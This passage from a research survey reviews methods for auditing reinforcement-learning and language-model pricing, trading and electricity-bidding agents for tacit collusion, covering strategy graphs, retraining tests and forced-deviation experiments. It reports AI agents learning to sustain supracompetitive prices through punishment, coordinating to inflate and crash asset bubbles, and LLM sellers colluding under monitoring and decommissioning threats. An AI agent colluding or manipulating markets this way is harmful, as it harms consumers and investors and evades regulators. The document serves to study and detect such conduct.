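Price levels fix one weakness of the unlabelled graph, since a list of attractors with their prices would reveal a high price protected by permanent punishment. The weighted score could still miss it, because in a 15-price game that attractor might contain one state out of 225 and add very little to the score. The auditor also needs to know the Nash and monopoly prices, which the unlabelled measures don't require. And a price-based score can't distinguish an enforced high price from one that nobody defends, because the pair that always charges 1.81 would score higher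 than the pair in the example. The disclosure also suggests retraining the agents without any information about past prices, which could help because if prices stayed high, punishment could not be the reason.

Zhou also studies how to remove high-price attractors. A second anonymous disclosure, *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), describes one procedure. In each state on a high-price cycle, it edits the Q-table so that the agent prefers its one-period best response over the collusive price. Because an edit can redirect paths to another high-price cycle, it then redraws the whole graph and repeats these steps until no such cycle remains.

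### Punishment without seeing the rival

A less demanding approach would be to check only what information an algorithm uses. Harrington suggested that, in the standard market, the law could prohibit algorithms whose prices depend on a rival's past prices, although he did not recommend this rule for real markets. Courthoud tested the idea by training 100 pairs of Q-learning agents that could see only their own last price. The agents chose from five prices in a market where customers switched more readily than in the standard one.

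The agents' profits ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. Self-punishment kept prices high. When one agent was forced to cut its price, it lowered the price even further before returning to the old level, while its rival, which could not see the cut, kept its own price high.

Courthoud explains why such an agent doesn't discover that it could undercut and keep the lower price. Late in training, the agent rarely tries a random price. If it does so once in 1,000 periods, it does so in two given consecutive periods only once in a million. It therefore almost always punishes itself after a trial cut, so the cut looks unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest calling a similar situation in the standard market a "self-confirming equilibrium". Each agent's beliefs are correct for the prices it meets, and it never tests them at other prices.

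### Retraining one agent

Courthoud's retraining test lets one agent try these longer plans. After two agents have settled on their rules, the auditor freezes firm B's rule and restarts firm A's exploration, so that A again tries many random prices before it settles on a new rule. If A learns to earn more than before, Courthoud takes this as a sign that the agents were colluding, because he assumes that a competitive rival leaves nothing to exploit.

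In Courthoud's simulations, the retrained agent found a more profitable rule both in the standard setting and when agents could see only their own prices. As a control, he retrained an agent against a rival that always charged the Nash price, and it found no rule more profitable than charging the Nash price itself.

That control is an easy one. In the standard market, the best rule A could learn depends on B's frozen rule as follows:

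| B's frozen rule | A's price before retraining | Best A can do | Gain per period | Does B enforce a high price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.47 | 1.47 | Stay at 1.47 | None | No |
| Always 1.81 | 1.81 | Charge 1.62 | 12% | No |
| 1.81 after matching prices, 1.47 otherwise | 1.81 | Stay at 1.81 | None | Yes |
| Best response to A's last price | 1.47 | Charge about 1.64 | About 6% | No |

The test would clear the only rival that enforces a high price, because no deviation is profitable when enforcement succeeds. It would flag the rival that always charges 1.81, whose high price may be a mistake. In the last row, B competes as hard as it can, but A gains by raising its price first, because B follows to about 1.55. An auditor could recognise this case because A raises its price after retraining instead of undercutting.

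The test works on Q-learning agents because they rarely learn to enforce their prices completely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable plans against nearly all their frozen agents, so a thorough retraining test should flag nearly all their pairs. But they take such gains as evidence that nothing enforces the price, which is the opposite of Courthoud's interpretation. A profitable new rule shows that an agent could have earned more than it did at the old prices. That is consistent with both interpretations, so the auditor needs other evidence to decide whether the agents had been coordinating.

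Courthoud considers the test impractical for real markets. The retrained firm loses money while its algorithm experiments, and all its rivals have to stop learning in the meantime.

### Retraining from one firm's records

He therefore proposes a version that uses only the data one algorithm has already collected. Its random price changes during learning act as small experiments. The procedure has three steps:

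1. For each situation and each price, find the most recent period in which the firm charged that price in that situation. Note the profit it earned and the situation that followed.
2. Assume the same would happen again, and calculate the most profitable rule.
3. Compare this rule with the one the firm uses.

The new rules consistently set more competitive prices when the agents had been colluding, but the evidence that they raised profits was weaker. When Courthoud ran the new rules against the real rival, agents that saw only their own prices seemed to earn higher profits, but the results were very noisy. In the standard setting, profits were not significantly higher, which he attributes to overfitting. Against a rival that always charged the Nash price, the method again found no better rule.

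Using only the latest observation makes each estimate noisy. Averaging over older observations would reduce the noise but add bias, because the rival may have behaved differently then. A market with 15 prices has 3,375 combinations of situation and price, and a settled agent may have last tried many of them when its rival was still choosing prices at random. An authority with one firm's records also couldn't run the new rule against the real rival, as Courthoud did in simulation, so it could only estimate the rule's profit from the old data.

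### An authority that learns when to audit

In *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms*, An, Xu and Zhu (2025) give the authority a learning algorithm of its own. Two Q-learning firms choose how much to produce, and the authority, also a Q-learning agent, decides each period whether to audit them. The authority observes both firms' output in the current and previous periods and the result of its last decision. If it audits, the firms must disclose their costs. The authority then calculates the Cournot quantities, the amounts independent firms would produce, and penalises firms that produced too little.

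Competing firms with a unit cost of 1 would each produce 0.333 in this market (the Cournot quantity), and a cartel would produce 0.25 per firm. Without an authority to audit them, the firms learned to produce 0.274. With one, they learned to produce about the Cournot quantity or slightly more. When catching collusion was worth at least twice the cost of an audit, the authority learned to audit if both firms produced less than the Cournot quantity, as the theoretical model predicted.

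Results were less clear when each firm's cost varied at random between 0.75 and 1.25. A high-cost firm has an honest reason to produce little, and the authority can't see costs until it audits. The average output at the end of learning depended on the authority's reward:

| Reward for catching collusion, relative to the cost of an audit | Average output per firm |
|---|---|
| No authority | 0.316 |
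| 1 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.349 |

With the larger rewards, output exceeded the competitive average, mainly because high-cost firms produced more than they would under competition. The authority audited low output more often, so honest high-cost firms also had a reason to produce more.

The firms adapted to the authority's standard too. When An and colleagues allowed output as low as ten elevenths of the Cournot quantity, firms with fixed costs reduced their output to about 0.30, roughly the new limit. In another variant, where the authority saw only the market price, it audited more often early on and the firms reached their final output sooner.

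These results measure how well the audit deters collusion, but not how accurate it is. An and colleagues don't report how often the authority audited innocent firms or missed collusion, and they give the authority no penalty for a mistaken audit beyond the audit's cost. The audit is also based on firms' output rather than their decision rules, so it would penalise firms that produced too little by mistake.

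### Comparing the methods

Eschenbaum and Meylahn report correlations, while Courthoud, like An and colleagues, reports outcomes such as prices, profits and output. None gives rates of false alarms or missed cases, so the types of error below are known but their frequency is uncertain.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumptions | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy graph (Eschenbaum and Meylahn) | Both frozen policies' responses in every state | Fixed rules without randomness, and few enough states to list | Misses permanent punishment; finds bottlenecks in some competing pairs |
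| Graph with price levels (Zhou; *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems*) | The same responses, plus benchmark prices for the disclosure's score | The same, and accurate benchmarks for that score | A high score doesn't distinguish enforced prices from mistakes |
| Retraining (Courthoud) | Control of one algorithm, with its rivals frozen | An agent can exploit colluding rivals but not competing ones | Clears complete enforcement; flags mistaken high prices and some competing rivals |
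| Retraining from records (Courthoud) | One firm's log, including its random price changes | Rivals still respond as they did in the latest observations | Noisy; predicted gains may not appear in the market |
| Learning authority (An and colleagues) | Output or market prices, and costs when it audits | Output below the Cournot quantity indicates collusion | Can't tell high costs from collusion before an audit; a loose standard permits low output |

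## Can trading agents in financial and electricity markets be audited this way?

Most tests so far were designed for agents that post prices their rivals can see. A trading agent instead chooses how much to buy or sell, and the market price moves with everyone's orders, including those of people who trade for unrelated reasons. Neither the agent nor an auditor can therefore be sure that a rival caused an unusual price.

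### What traders gain by colluding

Economists usually study this problem with a model that Kyle published in 1985. A few informed traders know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for other reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker, the dealer who fills the orders, sees only their total and sets the price accordingly. With two informed traders, the price is

$$p = \bar{v} + \lambda\,(x_1 + x_2 + u)$$

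where $\bar{v}$ is the asset's average value, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the informed orders and $u$ is the noise traders' total order. The price impact $\lambda$ is the amount by which one extra unit of buying raises the price. If the asset turns out to be worth $v$, informed trader $i$ earns $(v-p)\,x_i$.

Suppose the asset's value and the noise orders both have a standard deviation of 1. If the two informed traders compete, each orders 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset is worth more than average, and the price impact is 0.47. Buying more would push the price up too far. But each trader ignores the fact that its order also makes the other's purchase more expensive, so a cartel would have each of them order only 0.53. These are the average profits when the asset is worth one unit more than usual:

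| Orders | Trader 1 earns | Trader 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both order 0.71 (Nash) | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Both order 0.53 (cartel) | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Trader 1 orders 0.80, trader 2 orders 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

The cartel earns one eighth more profit than its members would earn in total by competing, but each member is tempted to trade more than its share. Informed traders therefore collude by trading less than they would under competition. This makes prices less accurate, because the price moves only half way to the asset's true value, compared with two thirds of the way under competition.

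These figures are calculated with the price impact fixed at 0.47. In Kyle's model, a market maker who knew about the cartel would raise the price impact to 0.50, and the cartel would earn only 6 percent more than competing traders.

### Threats and bad luck

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents and added two other kinds of participant: investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's average value, and a market maker who tries to avoid holding unsold stock. When these investors dominate the market, the price impact hardly depends on what the informed traders do, much as in the fixed-impact example.

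Before running simulations, Dou and colleagues worked out when rational traders could enforce restraint. The traders would use a price trigger. They order cautiously, but if good news moves the price above

$$E[p_t \mid v_t] + \omega\lambda\sigma_u$$

they may switch to competitive orders for some time. The first term is the price they expect if everyone is cautious, $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the noise orders, and $\omega$ sets how large a surprise they tolerate. A matching threshold applies to bad news.

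Suppose the traders choose $\omega = 1.645$, so that noise alone sets off the trigger 5 percent of the time. In the third row of the table, trader 1 orders 0.27 units too many. If noise orders have a standard deviation of 1, the excess raises the chance of setting off the trigger to only 8 percent. If their standard deviation is 0.1 and the price impact is still 0.47, the chance is 84 percent. A threat to punish is therefore useful only when noise is low.

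In Kyle's original market, even low noise wouldn't make cheating easier to detect, because informed traders place smaller orders when they have less noise to hide behind. With a tenth of the noise, the competitive order and the amount by which a trader is tempted to exceed the cartel's order are both a tenth as large. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers can work only if noise is low enough and investors who ignore news have a large enough presence in the market.

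The Q-learning agents earned more than competitive profits in both kinds of market, but for different reasons. Where the theory allowed price triggers, the agents learned something close to one: they mostly traded cautiously, but traded aggressively after the price had responded strongly to news. In the other kind of market, they traded cautiously without any such rule, because they had learned from unlucky results to avoid large orders.

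The numbers in the table can illustrate how this happens. Suppose a myopic agent faces a rival that always orders 0.53, and correctly estimates that ordering 0.80 earns 0.298 and ordering 0.53 earns 0.265. It orders 0.80, but noise traders buy one unit at the same time and it loses 0.077. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the large order falls to 0.261, so it switches to the small one. It won't correct the estimate until it tries the large order again at random or bad luck lowers its estimate for the small order too. If the noise traders had sold one unit instead, the estimate would have risen to 0.336. The agent would then have kept placing the large order, and further trades would have brought the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it lowers the estimates for large orders more because they lose more when the price moves against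 them.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity", and they class both as collusion. Their definition requires only that agents earn more than they would in competition and could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that "artificial stupidity" may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, because nobody is enforcing anything. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling either mechanism collusion, because he takes the word to mean a secret agreement.

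### Telling the two apart

The two mechanisms respond differently when the researchers change the market or the agents:

| Change | Restraint enforced by threats | Restraint from learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| More patient agents | More collusion | Little effect |
| Fewer informed traders | More collusion | More collusion |
| Higher learning rate | Depends on how much the agents explore | More collusion |
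| Whose losses mainly pay for it | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

The last two rows come from a March 2025 version of the paper by Dou and colleagues. An auditor could make the first four comparisons only by retraining the agents, which requires the firms' code.

Querying frozen policies would be easier in this simulated market, because every period brings a new asset whose value is unrelated to the last one's. An agent that competes, and expects its rivals to compete, has no reason to respond to last period's price. If it trades more aggressively after a large price move, the auditor has found either a threat or a leftover from training. The trading record is also more informative than it was for settled pricing agents, because noise occasionally triggers the punishment.

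This advantage largely disappears for assets that people trade for longer than one period. Yesterday's share price carries information about the share's value today, so traders have many innocent reasons to respond to it.

The March 2025 version also weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that a firm will soon replace an agent whose high prices are a mistake. Dou and colleagues let their agents choose how sophisticated their learning was. The agents often settled together on less advanced learning, although any one could have earned more by upgrading alone. If one upgraded, the others would have to follow, and profits would shrink for all.

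### Agents that plan ahead

The same researchers have since studied agents that plan several steps ahead. The market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices are rising. The agents learned to buy heavily at the same time, let these investors push the price up further, and then sell together. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank conference, compares the resulting fall in price to a crash. Knowledge at Wharton presented the work to a wider audience in October, in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

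This kind of coordination is harder to sustain than ordinary restraint. Once a bubble is large, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others do. If no bubble forms, the agents can do little to punish whichever of them failed to take part. Dou reports that the agents, without communicating, dealt with both problems by combining price-trigger rules.

An audit designed for the Kyle market could easily miss these agents. They trade more aggressively than competitive traders would while the bubble grows, so an index that treats small orders as collusive would classify them as non-collusive. Forcing an agent to deviate in a single period might also reveal little if the bubble had not yet formed. The auditor would have to follow the agents through the bubble's entire rise and fall.

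### Two sellers with a deadline

Another group of studies concerns optimal execution, the problem of selling a large holding before a deadline without pushing the price down too far. Each sale lowers the price, which then only partly recovers. When two agents sell the same asset, each has an incentive to sell before the other lowers the price.

A two-period example shows the conflict. Each agent has 100 units to sell. Every unit sold lowers the price by 0.002 in the period of the sale, and by 0.001 permanently. An agent's cost is the value of its holding at the starting price minus the cash it receives:

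| Units sold in the first period | Agent A's cost | Agent B's cost |
|---|---|---|
| A sells 50, B sells 50 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| A sells 58.3, B sells 50 | 24.79 | 25.42 |
| A sells 55.6, B sells 55.6 (Nash) | 25.19 | 25.19 |

The pair does best when both agents sell at an even pace, but each agent gains by selling faster. Costs below the Nash level therefore correspond to prices above the Nash level in the standard market.

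In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2026, first released in 2024), Lillo and Macrì trained two agents with a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks. The agents' costs were below the Nash level, and their schedules were closer to the even pace. This held when the agents were tested at a different level of price volatility from the one they were trained at. But Lillo and Macrì didn't force either agent to deviate, so their results don't show whether the agents would have punished a rival that traded faster.

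Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of agents to sell 100 units each over ten periods. The agents saw past prices and their own past sales, but not their rival's. All ten pairs had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both agents had sold at an even pace.

To find a profitable deviation, the researchers trained new agents against a rival that followed the original agents' average schedule and never reacted. They then switched off learning in the original pairs and forced one agent to make only the first trade of the new schedule. In periods 2 to 5, the other agent sold more than it otherwise would have, which lowered the price while the first agent still had units to sell.

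Koulouris and Campajola set two checks for calling this response punishment. The first compares three costs for the deviator: $C_B$ without a deviation, $C_0$ with the deviation and no response from the rival, and $C_R$ with both the deviation and the response. The gain from deviating and the loss from punishment are

$$G = C_B - C_0, \qquad H = C_R - C_0$$

and the check requires $H$ to be at least as large as $G$ on average. It was larger in all 10,000 test cases, whichever agent deviated. The response cost the punishing agent almost nothing on average.

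For the second check, they measured how much of its holding the punishing agent moved to a different period. They calculated the smallest shift that could have removed the deviator's gain, allowing for the deviator's later adjustments. The actual shift exceeded this minimum in every run.

Agents that pass the first check must also pass the second, because the second check's minimum comes from an inequality that holds for any pair of schedules in this game. The second check could still help an auditor who knows only how far a trader's schedule moved, since too small a shift would rule out effective punishment.

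The evidence for punishment also has gaps. Koulouris and Campajola found nearby schedules that would have earned the punishing agent more while hurting the deviator less. They take this as a sign that the punishing agent was doing more than protecting itself. But the agents were not best-responding before the deviation, so the better schedules may only show that their training was imperfect. They tested only one forced trade, after which the deviator returned to its old rule. They also had no control group, such as agents that can't see past prices.

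They also report that similar deviations became more common during training until about episode 18,000 of 40,000, then rarer. They interpret this as growing deterrence. However, the training procedure steadily reduced the agents' random experiments until episode 30,000, which alone could have made unusual first trades rarer.

Noise would be the biggest obstacle outside the simulation. Koulouris and Campajola set random price movements to almost zero, so an agent could tell from any change in the price that its rival had done something unusual. The punishing agent's adjustments were at most about a tenth of a unit per period, which moves the price by about 0.0002 from a starting price of 10. Random movements of just 0.01 percent of the price per period would be five times as large as that. Koulouris and Campajola say future work should test whether the punishment survives stronger noise.

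### Power plants that bid for the right to generate

Electricity markets are closer to the pricing game because the same few firms repeatedly submit prices. Each firm bids the price at which it is willing to run its plants, and the grid operator chooses the cheapest combination that the transmission lines can carry. Line limits can leave a plant with little competition in its area, and its owner can then charge a high price without coordinating with anyone.

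Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained agents to bid on behalf of four power plants in a small simulated network. Their 18 scenarios differed in demand, in how much the plants' costs varied, and in whether the power lines had capacity limits. Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive benchmark, in which every plant bids its true cost. This is plausible because any three of the plants could have met even the highest demand. With line limits, prices rose much further above the benchmark.

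The researchers did not run their full tests on every scenario. They first calculated several indicators for each one: how far prices and profits exceeded the benchmark, how stable prices were, whether the agents' bids moved together, and how much each agent could gain by deviating. For plant $i$, the last of these is

$$\frac{\pi_i(\text{best response}) - \pi_i(\text{learned bid})}{\pi_i(\text{learned bid})}$$

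with the others' bids held fixed. This is regret as a share of profit.

They then looked for scenarios where behaviour was stable enough to disturb, bids were not simply at the highest level allowed, and at least one agent had something to gain from deviating. Three scenarios remained, all with line limits. The researchers applied three tests to each:

1. They forced one agent to bid for immediate profit over a stretch of periods, and checked whether the others lowered their bids and later raised them again.
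2. They retrained the agents to be short-sighted, with very little memory, and checked whether bids fell.
3. They replaced every agent's rule with a best response to the others' latest bids, one agent at a time. They checked whether the first to deviate gained initially but ended up with less than before.

| Scenario | Response to forced deviation | Short-sighted agents | Repeated best responses | Researchers' conclusion |
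|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals cut their bids, then recovered | Bids did not fall consistently, but punishment disappeared | Early gains, then generally lower profits | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals responded strongly | Same | Early gains, then lower profits for all | Consistent with tacit collusion |
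| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | Bids close to the original level, no punishment | Pattern absent | Market power from the network |

Prices in the third scenario were well above the benchmark too, but the deviating plant kept its gain because its rivals did not respond.

The evidence from the other two scenarios is weaker than three positive results would suggest. The second test was meant to show that bids fall when agents become short-sighted. Bids didn't fall consistently, but Seredyński and Tsaousoglou counted the test as supportive because punishment had disappeared. Agents with almost no memory can hardly respond to an earlier deviation, so that was almost certain to happen whether or not the original response was really punishment. The researchers also conclude that market power from the network explains part of the high bids in these scenarios.

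The third test can't distinguish enforced prices from mistaken ones. The made-up pair that always charges 1.81 would pass, because the first firm to cut its price earns more, but repeated best responses then bring both firms down to the Nash price, where they earn less than at 1.81.

The forced deviation is the most useful of the three, but it has the same weakness as in the pricing experiments, since a plant that is competing rather than coordinating may also lower its bid when a rival does. The study does not compare the responses with what each plant would have bid to maximise its own immediate profit.

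The training method is another reason for caution. During training, the part of each agent that evaluates its bids could use information about the whole market, including details that rival firms would not normally share. The agents then bid independently, but agents trained separately by competing firms might not have learned to coordinate so well.

### What real trading records contain

Authorities already hold much better records of trading than of shop prices. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail follows orders for shares and options from submission to execution and links them to accounts. European Union rules require trading venues to keep order records that identify the client and any algorithm that made the trading decision. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, collects both orders and completed trades in wholesale energy markets.

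Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its actions, to sort traders by strategy. *Behavior Based Learning in Identifying High Frequency Trading Strategies* (Yang, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) applied it to a simulated market for futures on the S&P 500 share index. The method inferred the reward that best explained each trader's orders, then used these rewards to distinguish high-frequency traders from others with more than 90 percent accuracy.

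This could help an authority decide which accounts to examine. It doesn't detect coordination, because it models one trader at a time and treats the others as part of the market that trader responds to. Two high-frequency traders could receive the same label whether they were competing or holding back together.

A trader's beliefs are the hardest thing for an auditor to reconstruct. Dou and colleagues point out that a trading firm typically has one team that predicts an asset's value and another that turns the prediction into orders. The auditor sees the orders but not the prediction. In the Kyle example, a cartel member that expects the asset to be worth 1.00 more than average orders 0.53 units, the same amount as a competing trader that expects it to be worth only 0.75 more. An auditor can therefore confuse a trader's beliefs with its conduct, just as it can confuse cost with conduct. If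 the asset expires soon, the auditor eventually learns its true value, but still doesn't know what the trader expected when it placed the order.

Many exchanges let traders hide all or part of an order from the public order book, which complicates an audit. An authority with full records can see these orders, but the other trading agents couldn't, so it has to work out what was visible to each agent at each moment. An auditor working from public data would miss some of the agents' actions.

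A firm may also run several algorithms through one account. Suppose it uses a cautious program in calm markets and a more aggressive one after large price moves. The account's record would look like that of a single agent following a price trigger, even if the firm switches programs only to manage its own risk. Algorithm identifiers help, but they don't show when a firm has retrained a program or changed its settings. An auditor who combined months of orders could mistake such a change for a response to a rival.

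Traders can also behave alike without responding to one another. Meng and Chen studied nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more similar as AI spread through the investment industry, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had simulated agents decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. All the Q-learning agents withdrew, even when the fund was sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after a bad experience and so never finds out that it was usually good. The cautious traders in noisy markets hold back for much the same reason.

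### Supervisors' warnings and actual use

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models could facilitate collusion or manipulation without their managers intending or knowing it. It also said a model might learn to profit from market stress and try to cause it. Dou and colleagues cite a similar warning from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose then chair, Gary Gensler, said machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour.

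Central bank conferences covered the subject in 2026, but the speakers were academics giving their own views. Goldstein presented the trading simulations at the European Central Bank's event. At the Jackson Hole symposium in August, Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argued that people may be unable to translate an AI agent's decision rule into concepts they understand. He recommended keeping some markets separate so that people could still run them if necessary. If he is right, behavioural tests matter more, because an auditor can force a deviation and measure orders and profits without having to interpret the rule.

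It is hard to estimate how many trading agents could learn to collude. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other large markets. That figure doesn't show how many programs choose their own orders by trial and error, since a program may use machine learning to predict prices and then trade by fixed rules. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 percent of financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, though the survey covered all kinds of financial work and is now two years old.

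The use of AI in financial trading is probably growing. The Straits Times reports a 2025 survey in which 58 percent of fund managers expected to use more AI in their investment process, up from 20 percent two years earlier. Dou and colleagues mention that the US exchange Nasdaq has won approval for a type of order that uses reinforcement learning, and that large hedge funds are adopting AI. But they caution in the March 2025 version of their paper that real trading programs may not rely on Q-learning alone, so these programs may not behave like the simulated ones.

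No published study has used these methods to audit a live trading agent for coordination. The traders, sellers and power plants in the deviation experiments were all simulated, and the researchers trained the agents themselves and knew the true values or costs. Authorities have the order records they need to look for suspicious patterns, but a deviation test would require access to the firms' agents or permission to place deliberately unusual orders in a real market.

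## Do the tests work on agents built from language models?

Unlike a Q-learning agent, an agent built from a language model has no table of responses, so an auditor can't draw its strategy graph or calculate the best plan against it. Researchers first studied these agents through their price records and written plans. Later experiments with forced deviations suggest that those records and plans are weaker evidence than they seemed.

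### GPT-4 in the standard market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play the standard pricing game for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written a period earlier. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion, describe demand or say that the rival was a program.

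The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and in the other, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the Nash price with both versions, but were clearly higher with the profitability version, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. The average price with the undercutting version was 1.69. When the researchers tried the profitability version on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79. The Q-learning agents had needed about 850,000 periods of practice to reach similar prices.

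### The rival's last price

To find out whether the agents were punishing each other, Fish and colleagues ran a regression on the prices from periods 101 to 300:

$$p_i^t = \alpha_i + \gamma\, p_i^{t-1} + \delta\, p_j^{t-1} + \varepsilon_i^t$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the agent's price in period $t$, $p_j^{t-1}$ is its rival's price one period earlier, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each firm in each run. The coefficient $\delta$ measures how closely the agent follows its rival, and $\gamma$ measures how slowly its own price changes.

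| Instructions | Own last price ($\gamma$) | Rival's last price ($\delta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability version | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Undercutting version | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Agents with the profitability version therefore followed their rivals more closely and for longer. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a reward–punishment scheme and note that it was stronger in the runs with higher prices.

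However, the estimated response is smaller than competition alone could produce. By these estimates, if the rival cuts its price by 0.20 and keeps it there, an agent with the profitability version lowers its own price by 0.02 in the next period and eventually by 0.04. A firm that cares only about current profit would lower its price by about 0.08 at once.

Tran and Yu tested the regression on agents that had no reason to punish anyone, because their instructions were to maximise only current profit. The agents were based on gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI has released for anyone to run. The coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.21, twice the GPT-4 figure, so a positive coefficient is not evidence of punishment. A small coefficient doesn't rule out punishment either, because the regression averages over many minor price changes and the data may include few cuts large enough to provoke a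 response.

### Plans to avoid a price war

The agents' written plans contained 88,419 sentences, only 239 of which mentioned a price war. In an automatic comparison of meaning, 221 of these were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Agents with the profitability version wrote about 60 percent of the 221.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They rewound a session to one of its early periods, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the agents charged an average of 0.039 more than they originally had. With sentences about undercutting instead, they charged 0.038 less. The researchers erased the insights in both experiments, so erasing them can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other, and what the agents write does affect what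 they charge.

But these experiments measure only how the inserted sentences affect the agent's own price. An agent may keep its price high because it fears a price war that its rival would never start. To establish enforcement, an auditor also has to know how the rival would respond.

Counting such sentences also predicts prices poorly. Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting version to tell agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. The agents' plans were then 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, but their average price stayed at 1.69.

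### Scoring sellers' reasoning

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) relied more heavily on what agents write. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each could trade one lot per round, worth \$80 to a seller and \$100 to a buyer. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each seller's private reasoning from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination), without seeing the messages between sellers.

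The scores were higher when sellers could message one another. They were very high from the start when the researchers added a message from a chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor profit margins. In some sessions a model also monitored the sellers' messages for collusion, and the researchers warned the sellers about it:

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
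|---|---|---|
| No messages | \$87.71 | \$613 |
| Messages | \$90.52 | \$451 |
| Messages and monitoring | \$86.24 | \$365 |
| Messages and threat | \$96.26 | \$378 |
| Messages, monitoring and threat | \$96.16 | \$450 |

Sellers who could talk to each other coordinated more in their reasoning but earned less on average, although the profit estimates are too imprecise to confirm this difference. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers under threat sold roughly 23 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 79 for sellers who couldn't communicate. The sellers under threat seem to have held out for prices that buyers often refused to pay.

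The price benchmark is also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues treat \$90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from \$80 to \$100 would clear the market, so \$96 is not clearly above the competitive level. The researchers also did not force one seller to undercut the others to see how the others would respond.

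### How Tran and Yu's audit works

Tran and Yu designed an audit around that missing response. In a copy of the running market, they force one agent to deviate for a single period, usually by cutting its price 10 percent or charging its best-response price. They then compare the rival's prices with those in the original market.

Both markets use the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the random part of a language model's word choices. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the deviator cuts to 1.63 in the copy. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original market, it has matched the cut in full, which Tran and Yu record as a response of 1.00. They count a response as enforcement if the cut is unprofitable and the response exceeds that of a best-responding firm, which is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

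The same tests are also run on placebos, agents that can't be colluding. Some are told to consider only the current period, and others trade alone. Agents based on the model Qwen3-32B followed a cut by 0.51, more than a best-responding firm would. But versions told to consider only the current period followed it by 0.48, so the response could not be attributed to a long-term strategy.

Another check is to change the units by multiplying every amount of money by ten. This leaves the collusion index of any equilibrium unchanged, competitive or collusive, so a change in the index suggests that the agent is following a fixed rule, such as adding half a unit to cost. Passing the check doesn't prove that the agent has a strategy, since a rule such as charging twice the cost also leaves the index unchanged.

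Finally, Tran and Yu check that the audit detects agents known to punish. Q-learning agents in the standard market responded to a price cut by lowering their own price 1.30 times as much. Language-model agents told to charge the Nash price for one period after a cut lowered theirs 1.72 times as much. The cut lost money in both cases. The audit worked less well in a trading market where agents saw only the total of all orders. Agents told to punish often reacted to random noise there, and their response to a real deviation was too small to distinguish from zero.

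### Two pairs with the same profits

The audit's most useful result is about agents that Tran and Yu trained themselves, starting from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They used GRPO, a training method that runs several sessions at once and makes the model more likely to repeat answers that earned more than the group's average.

They trained one agent against a rival that copied its last price. Undercutting this rival gained customers for one period but led to a matching cut in the next, so the agent learned to keep its price high. They trained another against a rival that normally charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the periods. This agent learned to match the cuts. The researchers then paired each agent with a copy of itself:

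| | Trained against a copying rival | Trained against a cheating rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price both firms charge | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit, relative to Nash profit | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Response to a 10% cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Deviator's gain, as a share of one period's Nash profit | +39% | −18% |
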